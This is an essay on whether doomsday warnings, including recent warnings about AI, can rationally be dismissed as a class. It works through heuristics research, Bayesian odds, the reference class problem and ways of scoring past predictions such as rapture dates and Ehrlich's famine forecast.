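# When is it rational to dismiss doomsday claims as a class?

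## What the rule says and when a rule of thumb is rational

A doomsday claim is a claim that a catastrophe will, or may with some stated probability, kill a large part of humanity or end civilisation. Over the past century people have made such claims about chemical weapons, famine, nuclear war, climate change and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Many people reject these claims without examining them, because claims of that kind have been wrong or have served those who made them. This dismissal rule is a heuristic, a simple rule for judging or deciding that ignores part of the available information. In this case, it ignores all the evidence the warner offers. Psychologists have spent about thirty years working out when such rules succeed, and we can use their results to judge the dismissal rule without first settling whether any particular catastrophe is coming.

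### The rule in use

A recent example is the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), which targets Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic and had posted a warning about the technology. The editors placed three quotations above their text. One is from Coxon. Another, which they attribute to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and date to 2018, is a warning that humanity will be wiped out unless it gives up fossil fuels within five years. The last is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the following decade. The editors write that they would be concerned "if we hadn't heard countless predictions" of the kind before. That reason isn't specific to AI and would apply equally to a warning about anything else.

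The quotation from Coxon at the head of the editorial reads "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." But in the original post, which both Fortune (2026) and the body of the editorial quote, Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could" do so. The first claim is about what AI can do and the second is about what its builders believe, so different facts would refute them. Anyone tallying doomsday claims has to decide which one to record.

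The editors argue from the track record, as does the political scientist John Mueller (2026), who in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* puts AI at the end of a long line of failed forecasts of world war. Other critics argue from self-interest. According to *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington policy institute CSIS, companies and commentators have learned to use the public's taste for apocalypse to win attention. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presenting extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball (2026) uses both arguments in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holding that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that a job in the industry makes a commentator less reliable. Coxon had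 expected the charge of self-interest. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that senior people in the field voice more fear in private than they do to the press.

Either ground for dismissal, the track record of doomsday claims or the self-interest of the speaker, can apply without the other. The track record counts against a claim even when the speaker has given up a salary to make it. A firm that sells flood defences gains from flood warnings, which is a reason to doubt the firm even though floods do happen.

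The rule comes in three strengths. In the mildest version, people start from a low probability and adjust it as they examine the evidence. In a stricter version, they don't spend time on the claim, because there are too many such claims to examine, though they may still think it has one chance in a hundred of being true. In the strictest version, they treat the claim as false and plan as though the chance were zero. A long run of failed predictions directly supports only the low starting probability. To refuse to spend any time on the claim, a person must also believe that examining it would take more time than the likely benefit justifies. To treat it as false, a person must believe that the remaining chance doesn't justify any precaution. Critics easily switch between these versions because they cite the same failed predictions in support of all three.

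### Judging a rule by its surroundings

Both grounds look poor as logic, because neither "others were wrong, so you are wrong" nor "you profit from this, so it is false" is a valid inference. Researchers who study heuristics apply a different test. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, hold that a heuristic's success depends on how well it fits the structure of the environment in which people use it, and that no heuristic is rational or irrational in itself. The degree of fit is called its ecological rationality. Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, borrow a comparison from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who likened the mind and the world to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Nobody can tell how scissors cut by looking at one blade. Researchers therefore need to find the environments in which a given heuristic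 works and those in which it will fail.

Their tennis example shows such a fit. Novices asked to predict Wimbledon matches mostly picked the player whose name they recognised. For the 2003 men's matches, the novices' collective recognition was right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. Recognition worked because people talk about players who win. People also seem to notice when recognition is a poor guide. For example, few people who have heard of Chernobyl infer from this that it is a big city. The dismissal rule also relies on a single feature, that a claim belongs to a kind that has failed before. It will work well as long as whatever made the old claims fail also applies to the new one.

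The kind of uncertainty matters too. Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, defines a small world as a situation, such as a lottery, in which a person knows every possible future state and consequence. In a large world, the list of possible states is incomplete, or nobody could complete it, because things change in unexpected ways. *Opium in science and society* (2018) traces the first term to the statistician Leonard Savage and the second to the economist Ken Binmore. Savage thought it ridiculous to apply the full theory of rational choice even to planning a picnic. Doomsday claims belong to large worlds almost by definition, because nobody can list every use of a new weapon or machine, or every remedy people may find for it.

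In a large world, extra information can make predictions worse, as in flu forecasting. Google Flu Trends used 45 variables, chosen from 50 million search queries, to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. It had learned from several years of data that flu comes in winter, and it missed the swine flu of 2009. Google's engineers then raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version overestimated the share in 100 of 108 weeks. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared the system's estimates from March 2007 to August 2015 with a rule that uses only one number, last week's share, and predicts that this week's will be the same. Google's system was off by 0.38 percentage points on average and the rule by 0.20. With the figures that health authorities first released, before revising them, the errors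 were closer, at 0.42 and 0.27.

Two sources of error explain why a simple rule can forecast better than a complex model. A model with many adjustable parts fits chance features of its training data, so its forecasts vary from one sample to the next, which statisticians call variance. A rule with no adjustable parts has no such variance, but it may err consistently in one direction, which they call bias. Where the future differs from the past, variance can add more error than bias. But in a later test that Gigerenzer cites, the simple rule's advantage depended on how far ahead the forecast was. No complex model beat last week's figure one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three or four weeks.

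This does not support the dismissal rule. *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* distinguishes simplicity from adaptability, and the dismissal rule has only simplicity. The flu rule uses only the newest observation, whereas the dismissal rule relies on the old record and ignores the newest observation, which is whatever the warner has noticed. In the flu study, the closest equivalent to a fixed verdict was a forecast of zero flu every week, which Katsikopoulos and colleagues included as a benchmark. It missed by 1.94 points on the first-released figures.

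Gigerenzer gives an even closer example. Among many hundreds of children, one has had an accident swimming in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees. Yesterday a neighbour reported that a crocodile had eaten her child in the river. The river still has the better long-term safety record, but a sensible parent sends the child to climb trees instead, because there is good reason to suspect that the river has changed.

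Whether a world counts as large depends partly on who is trying to understand it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) formalizes this with a learner who tries to find the true state among *N* possible ones and has mental capacity *M*. The world is small when *N*/*M* is small and big otherwise. In big worlds, the best available way of learning ignores some information. A claim about an engineered virus may therefore be a fairly small problem for a virologist and a very big one for a newspaper reader, which gives the reader a stronger reason to use a rule of thumb.

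### Four outcomes and some arithmetic

So far we have judged a rule by how often it is right. That is too coarse for warnings, because there are two ways to be right about a warning and two ways to be wrong.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Heed the warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Ignore the warning** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Someone who dismisses every warning never raises a false alarm, but also never recognises a real danger. If real dangers are rare, this person will build up a long list of correctly dismissed warnings whether or not they have any judgement.

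To say how likely a danger is, two more terms are necessary. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one, and the base rate is the share of cases in that class that turned out true. A likelihood ratio measures the force of a piece of evidence: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, combines them most simply when the probabilities take the form of odds:

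*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 past warnings came true, so the odds on the next one start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Suppose also that independent specialists had confirmed the warner's data in 8 of every 10 true cases and 1 of every 10 false ones. The likelihood ratio of such confirmation is 8, so a new warning that has it stands at odds of 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 8 true warnings and 99 false ones in the old record had such confirmation, and 8 out of 107 is about 7.5%. Even with this good evidence, the new warning is probably false, but it is more than seven times as probable as before, and a person who dismissed it unheard would miss that change.

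The two grounds for dismissal affect different terms in the formula. The track record sets the odds before the evidence, and the charge of self-interest concerns the likelihood ratio. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not there was a danger, the ratio is 1 and the warning does not change the odds. Even a correct charge is a reason to discount only the warner's word. It is not evidence that the danger is absent or a reason to discount data that other people can check.

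Gigerenzer would object to this exercise, because he holds that in a large world nobody can construct meaningful probabilities, even subjective ones. His objection counts against any precise probability for the end of civilisation, but it counts equally against people who dismiss doomsday claims by treating a past frequency as a future probability. Anyone who wants to use the past record as evidence needs some way to say how much it counts, and the odds form at least shows whether their reasoning is consistent. Bayesians and advocates of heuristics may also disagree less than they think. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that someone who reasons by Bayes's rule but does not know how reliable her cues are has good reason to stop after checking a few strong ones, though she does still have to check those.

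### Right 999 times in 1,000

In 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a security guard at a pillow shop that almost nobody wants to rob. Each time the guard checks a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is useless, because the shop could replace him with a rock that had "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the story in *Rock is Strong* in order to answer it.

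The four outcomes show how the guard in the story lost his value. Suppose three guards each hear the same 1,000 noises, one of which is made by a robber. The first is the guard in the story, the second investigates every noise, and the third has a good ear and investigates 21 noises, including the robber's.

| Guard | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
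| Ignores every noise | 0 | 1 | 0 | 999 | 99.9% |
| Checks every noise | 1 | 0 | 999 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Checks 21 noises | 1 | 0 | 20 | 979 | 98.0% |

The guard who sleeps through the robbery gets a larger share of answers right than the guard who stops it, so anyone who chooses guards or commentators by that score will choose the wrong one. In Alexander's example, the queen of a volcanic island makes this mistake. Each year she punishes the advisers whose warnings came to nothing and promotes those who were sure all was well, until no one who can interpret the volcano's signs is left.

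Alexander adds that experts who follow the rule can create false confidence. Suppose the public puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000, then hears several experts agree that it is safe and lowers its estimate to one in 100,000. If the experts were only applying the same rule, they would have given the same answer whether or not disaster was coming, so their agreement had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reports that Alexander himself puts the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

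Mowshowitz thinks the rock deserves more credit. A nervous guard who thinks every gust of wind is 50% likely to be a burglar would do much better with the rock. It would correct his overestimates, and he would still ignore it if he heard someone shout "thief". Mowshowitz makes a similar case for a doctor in Alexander's essay who tells every patient to take two aspirin. By his count, she sees 160,000 patients in forty years and misses three fatal cancers, one of which was untreatable anyway. He weighs the two deaths she could have prevented against all the needless tests, and some needless treatments, that a more anxious doctor would have ordered.

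Mowshowitz also doubts the figure of 99.9%. A rule of dismissing perpetual-motion machines is always right, but a rule of dismissing strange-sounding medical ideas is right much less often, and its accuracy depends on what its user counts as strange. Warnings can also do harm. If hurricane warnings come true 2% of the time and each one keeps the ships in port, the town is better off with a forecaster who never gives any. He does not extend this argument to catastrophes that would kill everyone, where he says the calculation "looks very different". A former lifeguard who commented on his post gave an example in which even very high accuracy is not good enough. The chance that someone was drowning at any single glance at the pool was about one in 100,000, so a lifeguard who was right 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die.

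Between them the two writers leave the rule's worth depending on who uses it and for what. It can steady a reader whom every headline alarms, and it defeats the purpose of anyone whose job is to catch the exception. To decide whether a given dismissal was reasonable, a judge has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, since most of the answers depend on earlier ones:

1. With what class of past claims does the new one belong? A list that mixes oil shortages with human extinction will yield a different record from a list of extinction claims alone.
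2. How many claims in that class came true, and how many failed only because people acted on them?
3. What probability does the record give the next claim, when no one would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true?
4. How probable must a danger be before protection is worth its cost?
5. What do repeated false alarms do to the people who hear them?
6. Can a few quick checks, arranged in order as a fast-and-frugal tree, sort warnings better than a blanket refusal?
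7. If the warner gains from the alarm, how much less is the warning worth?
8. Does a new technology fall outside the record, as the crocodile did?
9. Would the person who dismisses this warning apply the same rule to one whose truth would be welcome?
10. What do the answers imply for the warnings about AI?

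## Choosing the class a doomsday claim is compared with

Anyone who dismisses a doomsday claim because earlier ones failed has chosen which earlier claims to compare it with. The Issues & Insights editors grouped Coxon's warning about AI with older ones about fossil fuels and famine. If they had grouped it with engineers' and chemists' warnings about their own products, the track record would have looked different.

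Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes, runs marathons and lives in Naples will live to 80. The insurer can look up survival among smokers, marathon runners or Neapolitans, and will find a different figure for each. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, gives the standard modern statement of the problem. Philosophers had mostly treated it as a fault in frequentism, the theory that a probability is the share of cases in a class. Hájek argues that it arises in some form for every theory of probability informative enough to guide a decision, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. He proposes that people speak only of an event's probability given some condition, such as membership of a class. This clarifies what the number means, but he concedes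 that it doesn't settle which number a person should act on.

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Insurers can do this because they have records of thousands of deaths. For doomsday claims, narrowness and reliable statistics conflict, because only a handful of past claims closely resemble a new one, and expanding the class to hundreds would mix very different claims.

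### Six candidate classes

| Class | What it shares with a new doomsday claim | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Dated religious prophecies | A total catastrophe, usually soon | Evidence that an unbeliever could check |
| Scares about new products | An unfamiliar technology, early data, press attention | Scale, since the feared harm is usually illness or accident |
| Forecasts of famine or exhausted resources | Projections by trained people, with deaths in the millions | Sudden onset, since shortages raise prices and give people time to find substitutes |
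| Forecasts of great-power war | Harm on a vast scale, arising from human rivalry | A new kind of hazard, since historians have many past wars to study |
| Specialists' hazard warnings | Measurements that other specialists can repeat | Usually scale, since most such hazards are local or affect few people |
| Claims of human extinction | The same outcome | A common cause, and any possibility of a recorded success |

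Critics often compare AI warnings with prophecy. Ancient Jewish and Christian writers expected history to end suddenly and be followed by eternal life in perfected bodies. Similarly, some AI enthusiasts expect people to upload their minds into machines and live on there. But this resemblance does not explain why the prophecies were false. The prophets had no information about the date they named, so the comparison counts against a new claim only to the extent that its author also lacks such information.

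*Memetic Judo #1*, an online essay answering people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, chooses the opposite class. A passage by Will Petillo excludes religious claims and keeps only those that a large share of the relevant experts supported. Petillo lists four: population growth outrunning the food supply, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He judges that the last three were real dangers that people averted or reduced, and concludes that we should presume the danger from AI is real too. He admits that he compiled the list from memory. His verdicts on those three also depend on what would have happened if nobody had acted, which is hard to check. An outsider applying his class to a new warning would first have to decide which experts are relevant and how many of them are enough.

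### Whether people thought trains would end the world

In late 2024 Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a round table at the DealBook Summit that people had once considered both trains and electricity "the end of the world". If so, people routinely respond to new technologies with extinction claims, and any new claim can be compared with a large class of failed ones.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI risk, looked for past claims that trains, electricity or nuclear power stations would cause human extinction. She found none about trains or electricity, and no credible one about nuclear power stations. The fears she found about trains concerned madness and brain injury. Doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed injured the brain, newspapers spread alarm about railway madmen, and Victorian by-laws assigned insane passengers to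 a separate carriage. For electricity, she found New Yorkers who were angry about deaths from overhead wires, including that of a lineman killed in public by a telegraph line that should have carried only a low voltage. She also found Thomas Edison's campaign to frighten the public away from alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse sold.

Hastings-Woodhouse's search was informal, and she was not neutral. She shares the worry about AI, and she wrote before she began that she was fairly confident of finding nothing. For electricity, she searched the web and questioned a chatbot, and she says she may have missed things. A Victorian preacher who took the railway for a sign of the Last Judgement might have left only a pamphlet that such a search would not find. Still, one serious extinction claim about trains would refute her, and Guo did not offer one.

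On this evidence, railway madness belongs among the scares about new products. It shows that doctors and journalists can take a mistaken fear of a machine seriously, which is a fair point to raise against any new alarm. But it was not a claim about extinction, so it can't be used to estimate how often such claims fail.

### One failed alarm, or a memory full of them

Even a well-documented false alarm is only one case. Scott Alexander makes this objection to a social media thread that used past fears of coffee to suggest that fears about AI would prove just as empty. He calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and parodies it by reasoning that because someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish. He also points out that people have worried too little about some dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin.

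How much an example proves depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose one listener thinks that nine alarms in ten are false and another thinks that only one in ten is. If a speaker draws one alarm at random from a complete list, it is nine times as likely to be false on the first listener's view as on the second's, so a false alarm is evidence for the first view. If the speaker went looking for a false alarm, they would have found one on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither listener has a reason to change their estimate.

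The best reply is that speakers mention coffee to remind listeners of the many failed alarms they already know about, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and don't offer it as proof. Alexander considers this reply and admits that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story is also a single case, and it works by reminding people of other experts who wrongly called something impossible. Alexander answers that remembered cases support a rule only if false alarms outnumber neglected dangers. He doubts that anyone has shown this and suspects that nobody could, though he grants that demanding such proof would rule out most ordinary argument.

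The reply is partly right. The Wimbledon novices did well relying on memory because people talk about players who win. But people also talk about false alarms, because they make good stories, whereas an alarm that proved correct becomes common knowledge. Hardly anyone now remembers the link between smoking and cancer as a scare. False alarms are therefore probably overrepresented among the alarms we remember, and we don't know by how much.

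Published lists can have the same fault. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers only scares that the council considers unfounded, from the cranberry scare of 1959 to the Alar scare of 1989 and later ones. In contrast, every case study in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a sound warning on which nobody took preventive action. A reader of either work could form a firm belief about warnings in general because of the editors' choice of cases.

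*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the second volume, tried to correct the imbalance by examining 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Only four cases met this definition. Some of the other 84 were warnings that had never led to regulation, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. The definition is suitable for measuring how often regulators overreact, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out mistaken warnings that regulators ignored.

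Sometimes people can't agree on whether an alarm failed. People once feared coffee partly because they thought coffee houses would breed revolution. The pseudonymous blogger algon33 argues in *the doomers were right* that they did, and that machines really did put textile workers out of work. The warnings came true by the standards of the people who gave them, though later generations may be content with the results.

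### The parallel dispute over conspiracy theories

For more than a decade, philosophers have debated the very similar rule of rejecting conspiracy theories without examining them. Taylor and Buenting (2010), in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*, named the two sides. Generalists hold that we can assess the rationality of conspiracy theories as a class, without looking at particular ones. Particularists, including Taylor and Buenting, hold that we must judge each theory on its own evidence. Their example is Watergate, which really was a conspiracy.

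Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends a moderate generalism. He accepts that history is full of real plots and that rejecting every conspiracy theory would be irrational. But he points out that anyone can produce a conspiracy theory about any event by treating the official account as a cover story, looking for gaps in it, finding somebody who benefited, and explaining the missing evidence as the work of skilful conspirators. Because this recipe always works, conspiracy theories will almost certainly appear whether or not there was a conspiracy, so their appearance has a likelihood ratio near 1.

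This argument carries over to doomsday claims if people make them about every new technology. Hastings-Woodhouse's search suggests that people predict local harm very often but extinction much less often, so the appearance of an extinction claim may be slightly more informative than that of a conspiracy theory. Even if the ratio were exactly 1, we should discount only the alarm itself and not any data behind it, as with the charge of self-interest.

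Boudry also argues that large plots leave traces in many places, such as documents, phone records and talkative accomplices. If honest investigators search for years and find none, believers have to imagine an ever larger and cleverer cover-up. This argument applies poorly to doomsday claims, because a future catastrophe has left no traces yet. His objection to theories that no evidence could count against applies better. It fits a prophet who moves the date whenever it passes, or who treats both calm and trouble as confirmation. But a listener can discover this fault only by examining the claim, which the dismissal rule tells them not to do.

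Dentith (2023), a particularist, objects in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that generalists reason from a biased sample. They know that certain theories are unfounded because somebody investigated them, and they extend that verdict to theories nobody has investigated. Unlike a conspiracy theory, a doomsday claim with a date fails without any investigation when the date passes. But claims about 2050, and claims with no date, have no result yet. Someone who extends the record of expired claims to these is making the inference that Dentith criticises.

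Some of the dispute between generalism and particularism is about words. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism* that generalism is true by definition if "conspiracy theory" means an unfounded theory about a conspiracy. If it means any theory about a conspiracy, particularism follows just as easily. Dentith and Tsapos (2024) reply in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism* that the choice of definition itself needs an argument, and that nobody can find out what is wrong with a kind of belief after defining it as faulty. The same problem arises if people use "doomsday" only for warnings that came to nothing, because it is then true by definition that doomsday claims always come to nothing.

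*Genuine Generalism*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Synthese*, offers a different basis for rejecting conspiracy theories as a class by defining them as theories undermined by the testimony of better-informed people. The same reasoning would apply to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would swallow the Earth, because physicists rejected it. But it gives no reason to dismiss a warning that comes from leading experts, or one on which they disagree.

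Dentith and Pigden (2026), in the abstract of a conference talk, argue that generalists face a dilemma. Mild scepticism towards conspiracy theories may be justified but is too weak to justify dismissing them, while scepticism strong enough to justify dismissal is false. The mildest and strictest versions of the dismissal rule face the same dilemma. Boudry takes the middle version when he defends the reply "that's just a conspiracy theory" partly on the ground that people don't always have time to investigate. But lack of time is a better excuse for having no opinion than for telling other people that the claim is false.

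A narrower rule is easier to defend. *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism* argues that the history of conspiracy theorising as a social practice can give us good, though not conclusive, reasons to reject at least some types of claim. After almost every terrorist attack, for instance, somebody makes the same claim that the government staged it, with only the names changed. Unlike predictions of disaster in general, prophecies that derive a date from scripture form a similarly uniform class, so a person can dismiss the next one without much risk.

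### One claim in three classes

Suppose a team of virologists publishes experiments on a modified virus and warns that it could kill a large part of humanity if it escaped. A reader who has never heard of the team wants to know whether such warnings tend to be right.

One possible class is the set of 31 public controversies between 1948 and 1971 that Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied, most of them about the safety of a product or technology. According to Resources' review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged with decades of hindsight which warnings had been valid. Petillo's four expert-backed warnings form another class, and claims of human extinction form a third.

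| Class | Record | What counts as "true" | Verdict on the virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of human extinction | None came true | Everyone died | Dismiss it |
| Mazur's health warnings | 18 of 31 (58%) | There was a real threat to health | Investigate it |
| Petillo's expert-backed warnings | 3 of 4 (75%) | There was a real danger, which people averted or reduced | Act on it |

The virus and the evidence are the same in each row, yet the reader's verdict ranges from dismissal to action. The percentages are also less certain than they look. Even if we treat the cases as random draws, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 74% for 18 out of 31, and about 30% to 95% for 3 out of 4. Petillo's class may resemble the new warning more closely, but it is too small to establish much.

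The three records also bear on different questions. Mazur's figure is a reason to think that the virus may well be dangerous to somebody, but not that it could kill a large part of humanity, since none of his 18 valid warnings concerned anything that did. The reader can split the claim into steps and find a separate class for each. Records of laboratory accidents bear on whether the virus would escape. Past pandemics, such as the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's population, bear on how many people it could kill. The record of similar experiments bears on whether the team's results would hold up when others repeated them. All three classes consist of real events with known outcomes, rather than predictions about the end of the world.

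### How to choose

A suitable class shares a mechanism with the new claim. To check this, we can ask why the old claims failed and whether the same cause would make the new one fail. Many forecasts of exhausted resources failed because rising prices led people to use less, dig deeper or switch to something else. Their failure is a good reason to doubt a new forecast that the world will run out of copper, but a poor reason to doubt a warning about a virus, because nothing like rising prices slows an infection as it spreads.

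The claims in the class should also rest on the same kind of evidence. A date worked out from scripture, a trend line extended for fifty years and a repeated laboratory result can all lead to the prediction that millions will die, but they go wrong in different ways and at different rates. Sorting claims this way takes a few minutes' reading, so anyone who does it has already given up the strictest form of the dismissal rule, which is to dismiss claims without reading them.

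Finally, the cases in the class should have been chosen before their outcomes were known. Mazur took his from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977, when scientists had yet to settle many of the questions. This kept Mazur from choosing cases to suit a conclusion, though the list still left out warnings that never became controversial. A reader with no such list can write down the class, and what would count as a success, before looking up how any of the cases ended. Trying a second class that someone on the other side would have chosen also helps. If the two classes lead to opposite conclusions, the reader has to examine the claim itself or rely on someone who has.

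## Counting how past warnings turned out

After choosing a class of past claims, people still have to count how many came true. Some claims are easy to score, such as the failed prediction that the world would end on 22 October 1844. Others are hard because the person giving the warning gave no date, stated only a probability, or persuaded people to remove the danger. Two honest people can get very different totals from the same list unless they first agree on how to score the hard cases.

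### Rules for scoring

To score a warning, we need to know exactly what the warner claimed, by when, and with what probability. Later quotations often omit part of this. For example, the Issues & Insights editors mock President Jimmy Carter for warning in 1977 that the world "could use up all the proven reserves of oil" by the end of the 1980s. In the speech, Carter was describing what would happen if consumption kept growing by 5% a year. It did not, so the fact that oil did not run out cannot refute him. Proven reserves also include only the oil that companies have already located and can profitably extract, so the figure can rise as they explore. The editors reply that American reserves have grown by 28% since then, but Carter was talking about the whole world.

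Another problem is that vague claims can be scored either way. Even algon33, who defends past doomsayers, concedes that they tended to say coffee houses would destroy society when they could have said coffee houses would breed rebels. A generous scorer marks the warning true because the rebels appeared, while a strict one marks it false because society survived. Either standard is defensible if the scorer applies it to every case, but critics tend to read failed warnings strictly and sympathisers generously.

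Most past warnings can be classed as true, false, averted or undecided. A warning is true if the event happened by the deadline and on roughly the stated scale. It is false if the deadline passed without the event and nobody had removed the cause. It is averted if people acted on the warning and independent evidence indicates that the harm would otherwise have come. Without such evidence, anyone whose prediction failed could claim that people had prevented the harm, even by prayer. All other warnings are undecided, including those with no deadline, unless later events have made them impossible.

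### How little one quiet decade shows

Warnings stated as probabilities need separate treatment. Mueller complains at the end of his essay that today's alarmists are cagier than their predecessors. He says that if they give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, and humanity survives the decade, they can claim to have been "90 percent right".

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade risks very little, because a quiet decade is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose a listener is evenly split between two views, that the 10% is correct and that the danger is nil. A quiet decade has a probability of 90% on the first view and 100% on the second, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9. After a quiet decade, the listener's confidence in the forecast should fall from 50% to about 47%.

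We need many such warnings to test the forecaster properly. If each predicted disaster independently has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that none of *n* disasters happens is 0.9ⁿ. This falls below 5%, a common threshold for doubting a hypothesis, at the 29th warning.

| Stated chance per decade | Chance of one quiet decade if the forecaster is right | Quiet results needed before we doubt the forecaster |
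|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |

If 29 experts warn about the same machine in the same decade, their warnings count as one test. Getting 29 independent tests would take 29 unrelated dangers or nearly three centuries. Nobody can wait that long, so it makes more sense to check each forecaster's short-range predictions. If a forecaster gave thirty ordinary events a 10% chance each and none happened, we have a reason to doubt the same forecaster's 10% estimate for doomsday.

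Statisticians often score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance of happening within a decade, a sceptic gives it zero, and it doesn't happen, the forecaster scores 0.01 and the sceptic scores 0. If it does happen, they score 0.81 and 1. Someone who predicted the catastrophe with certainty and was wrong, as in most of the famous failures, also scores 1, the worst possible score.

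### Dates for the end of the world

Dated prophecies are the easiest to score. William Miller, an American farmer, worked out from the Bible that Jesus would return between 1843 and 1844. When that period passed, his followers settled on 22 October 1844. That date passed too, and historians call the episode the Great Disappointment. Word&Way's *A Doomsday Prediction About the Rapture Is Spreading on TikTok* adds two later cases. A Korean group expected Jesus on 28 October 1992, and the Californian broadcaster Harold Camping spent millions of dollars telling people that the rapture, when believers would rise to heaven, would come on 21 May 2011. Camping had already named a date in 1994 and later named another in October 2011.

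In the most recent well-known case, Joshua Mhlakela, a South African preacher, said Jesus had told him the rapture would come on 23 and 24 September 2025. After those days passed, he told his followers to add 13 days to allow for the Julian calendar, as ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates* (2025) reported. The rapture did not come on the new dates either.

The total number of past predictions depends on what we count. SAN's *Rapture prediction fails to materialize on September 23* (2025) mentions at least ten widely shared rapture predictions. Longer lists of dates for the end of the world have more than a hundred entries and go back to the first century. Miller's movement, Camping and Mhlakela account for three failures if we count by preacher and at least seven if we count by date. Counting by preacher is fairer, because a second date from the same method is hardly a new test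 of it. The choice doesn't change the result for this class, since every prediction whose date has passed was false.

### Ehrlich's famines and the bet on metals

Ehrlich's 1970 forecast is nearly as easy to score, because it had a number and a deadline and no stated doubt. He predicted 100 to 200 million deaths a year, or one to two billion over the decade, in a world of about 3.7 billion people. By 1980, the population had grown to about 4.4 billion, and the forecast had proved false by a huge margin.

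We can't credit Ehrlich's warning with averting the famine he predicted. Plant breeders greatly increased wheat and rice yields in those years, but they had started that work in Mexico in the 1940s, long before he wrote. Still, the fear was not foolish. The CSIS commentary cites a 1964 *New Republic* article that declared the world had entered an age of famine, only about three years after a famine in China had killed tens of millions.

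Critics often add that Ehrlich lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980, Simon challenged him to pick any raw materials and bet that their prices would rise. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the basket cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him. The real price fell by 36%, and Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07 (Pooley and Tupy, *Luck or insight?*, HumanProgress, 2020).

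Simon may have won his bet with Ehrlich because he was right about scarcity or because he was lucky with the decade. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet using inflation-adjusted prices from 1900 to 2007. For every possible starting year, they calculated how much equal dollar amounts of the same five metals would have gained or lost after ten years. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 ten-year bets, with an average return of 10.5%. Over 25 years, he would have won 59.0% of 83 bets, with an average return of 13.8%. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

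The 98 bets overlap, which makes these figures weaker evidence than they appear. Bets starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years of prices, so the full set contains only about ten separate decades. An earlier study cited by Kiel and colleagues looked at the ten decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins. Kiel and colleagues' data also end in 2007, during a boom in metal prices, which favours Ehrlich in the last few periods. On this evidence, Simon's chance of winning was close to even, so his win only weakly supports any general law that resources become cheaper.

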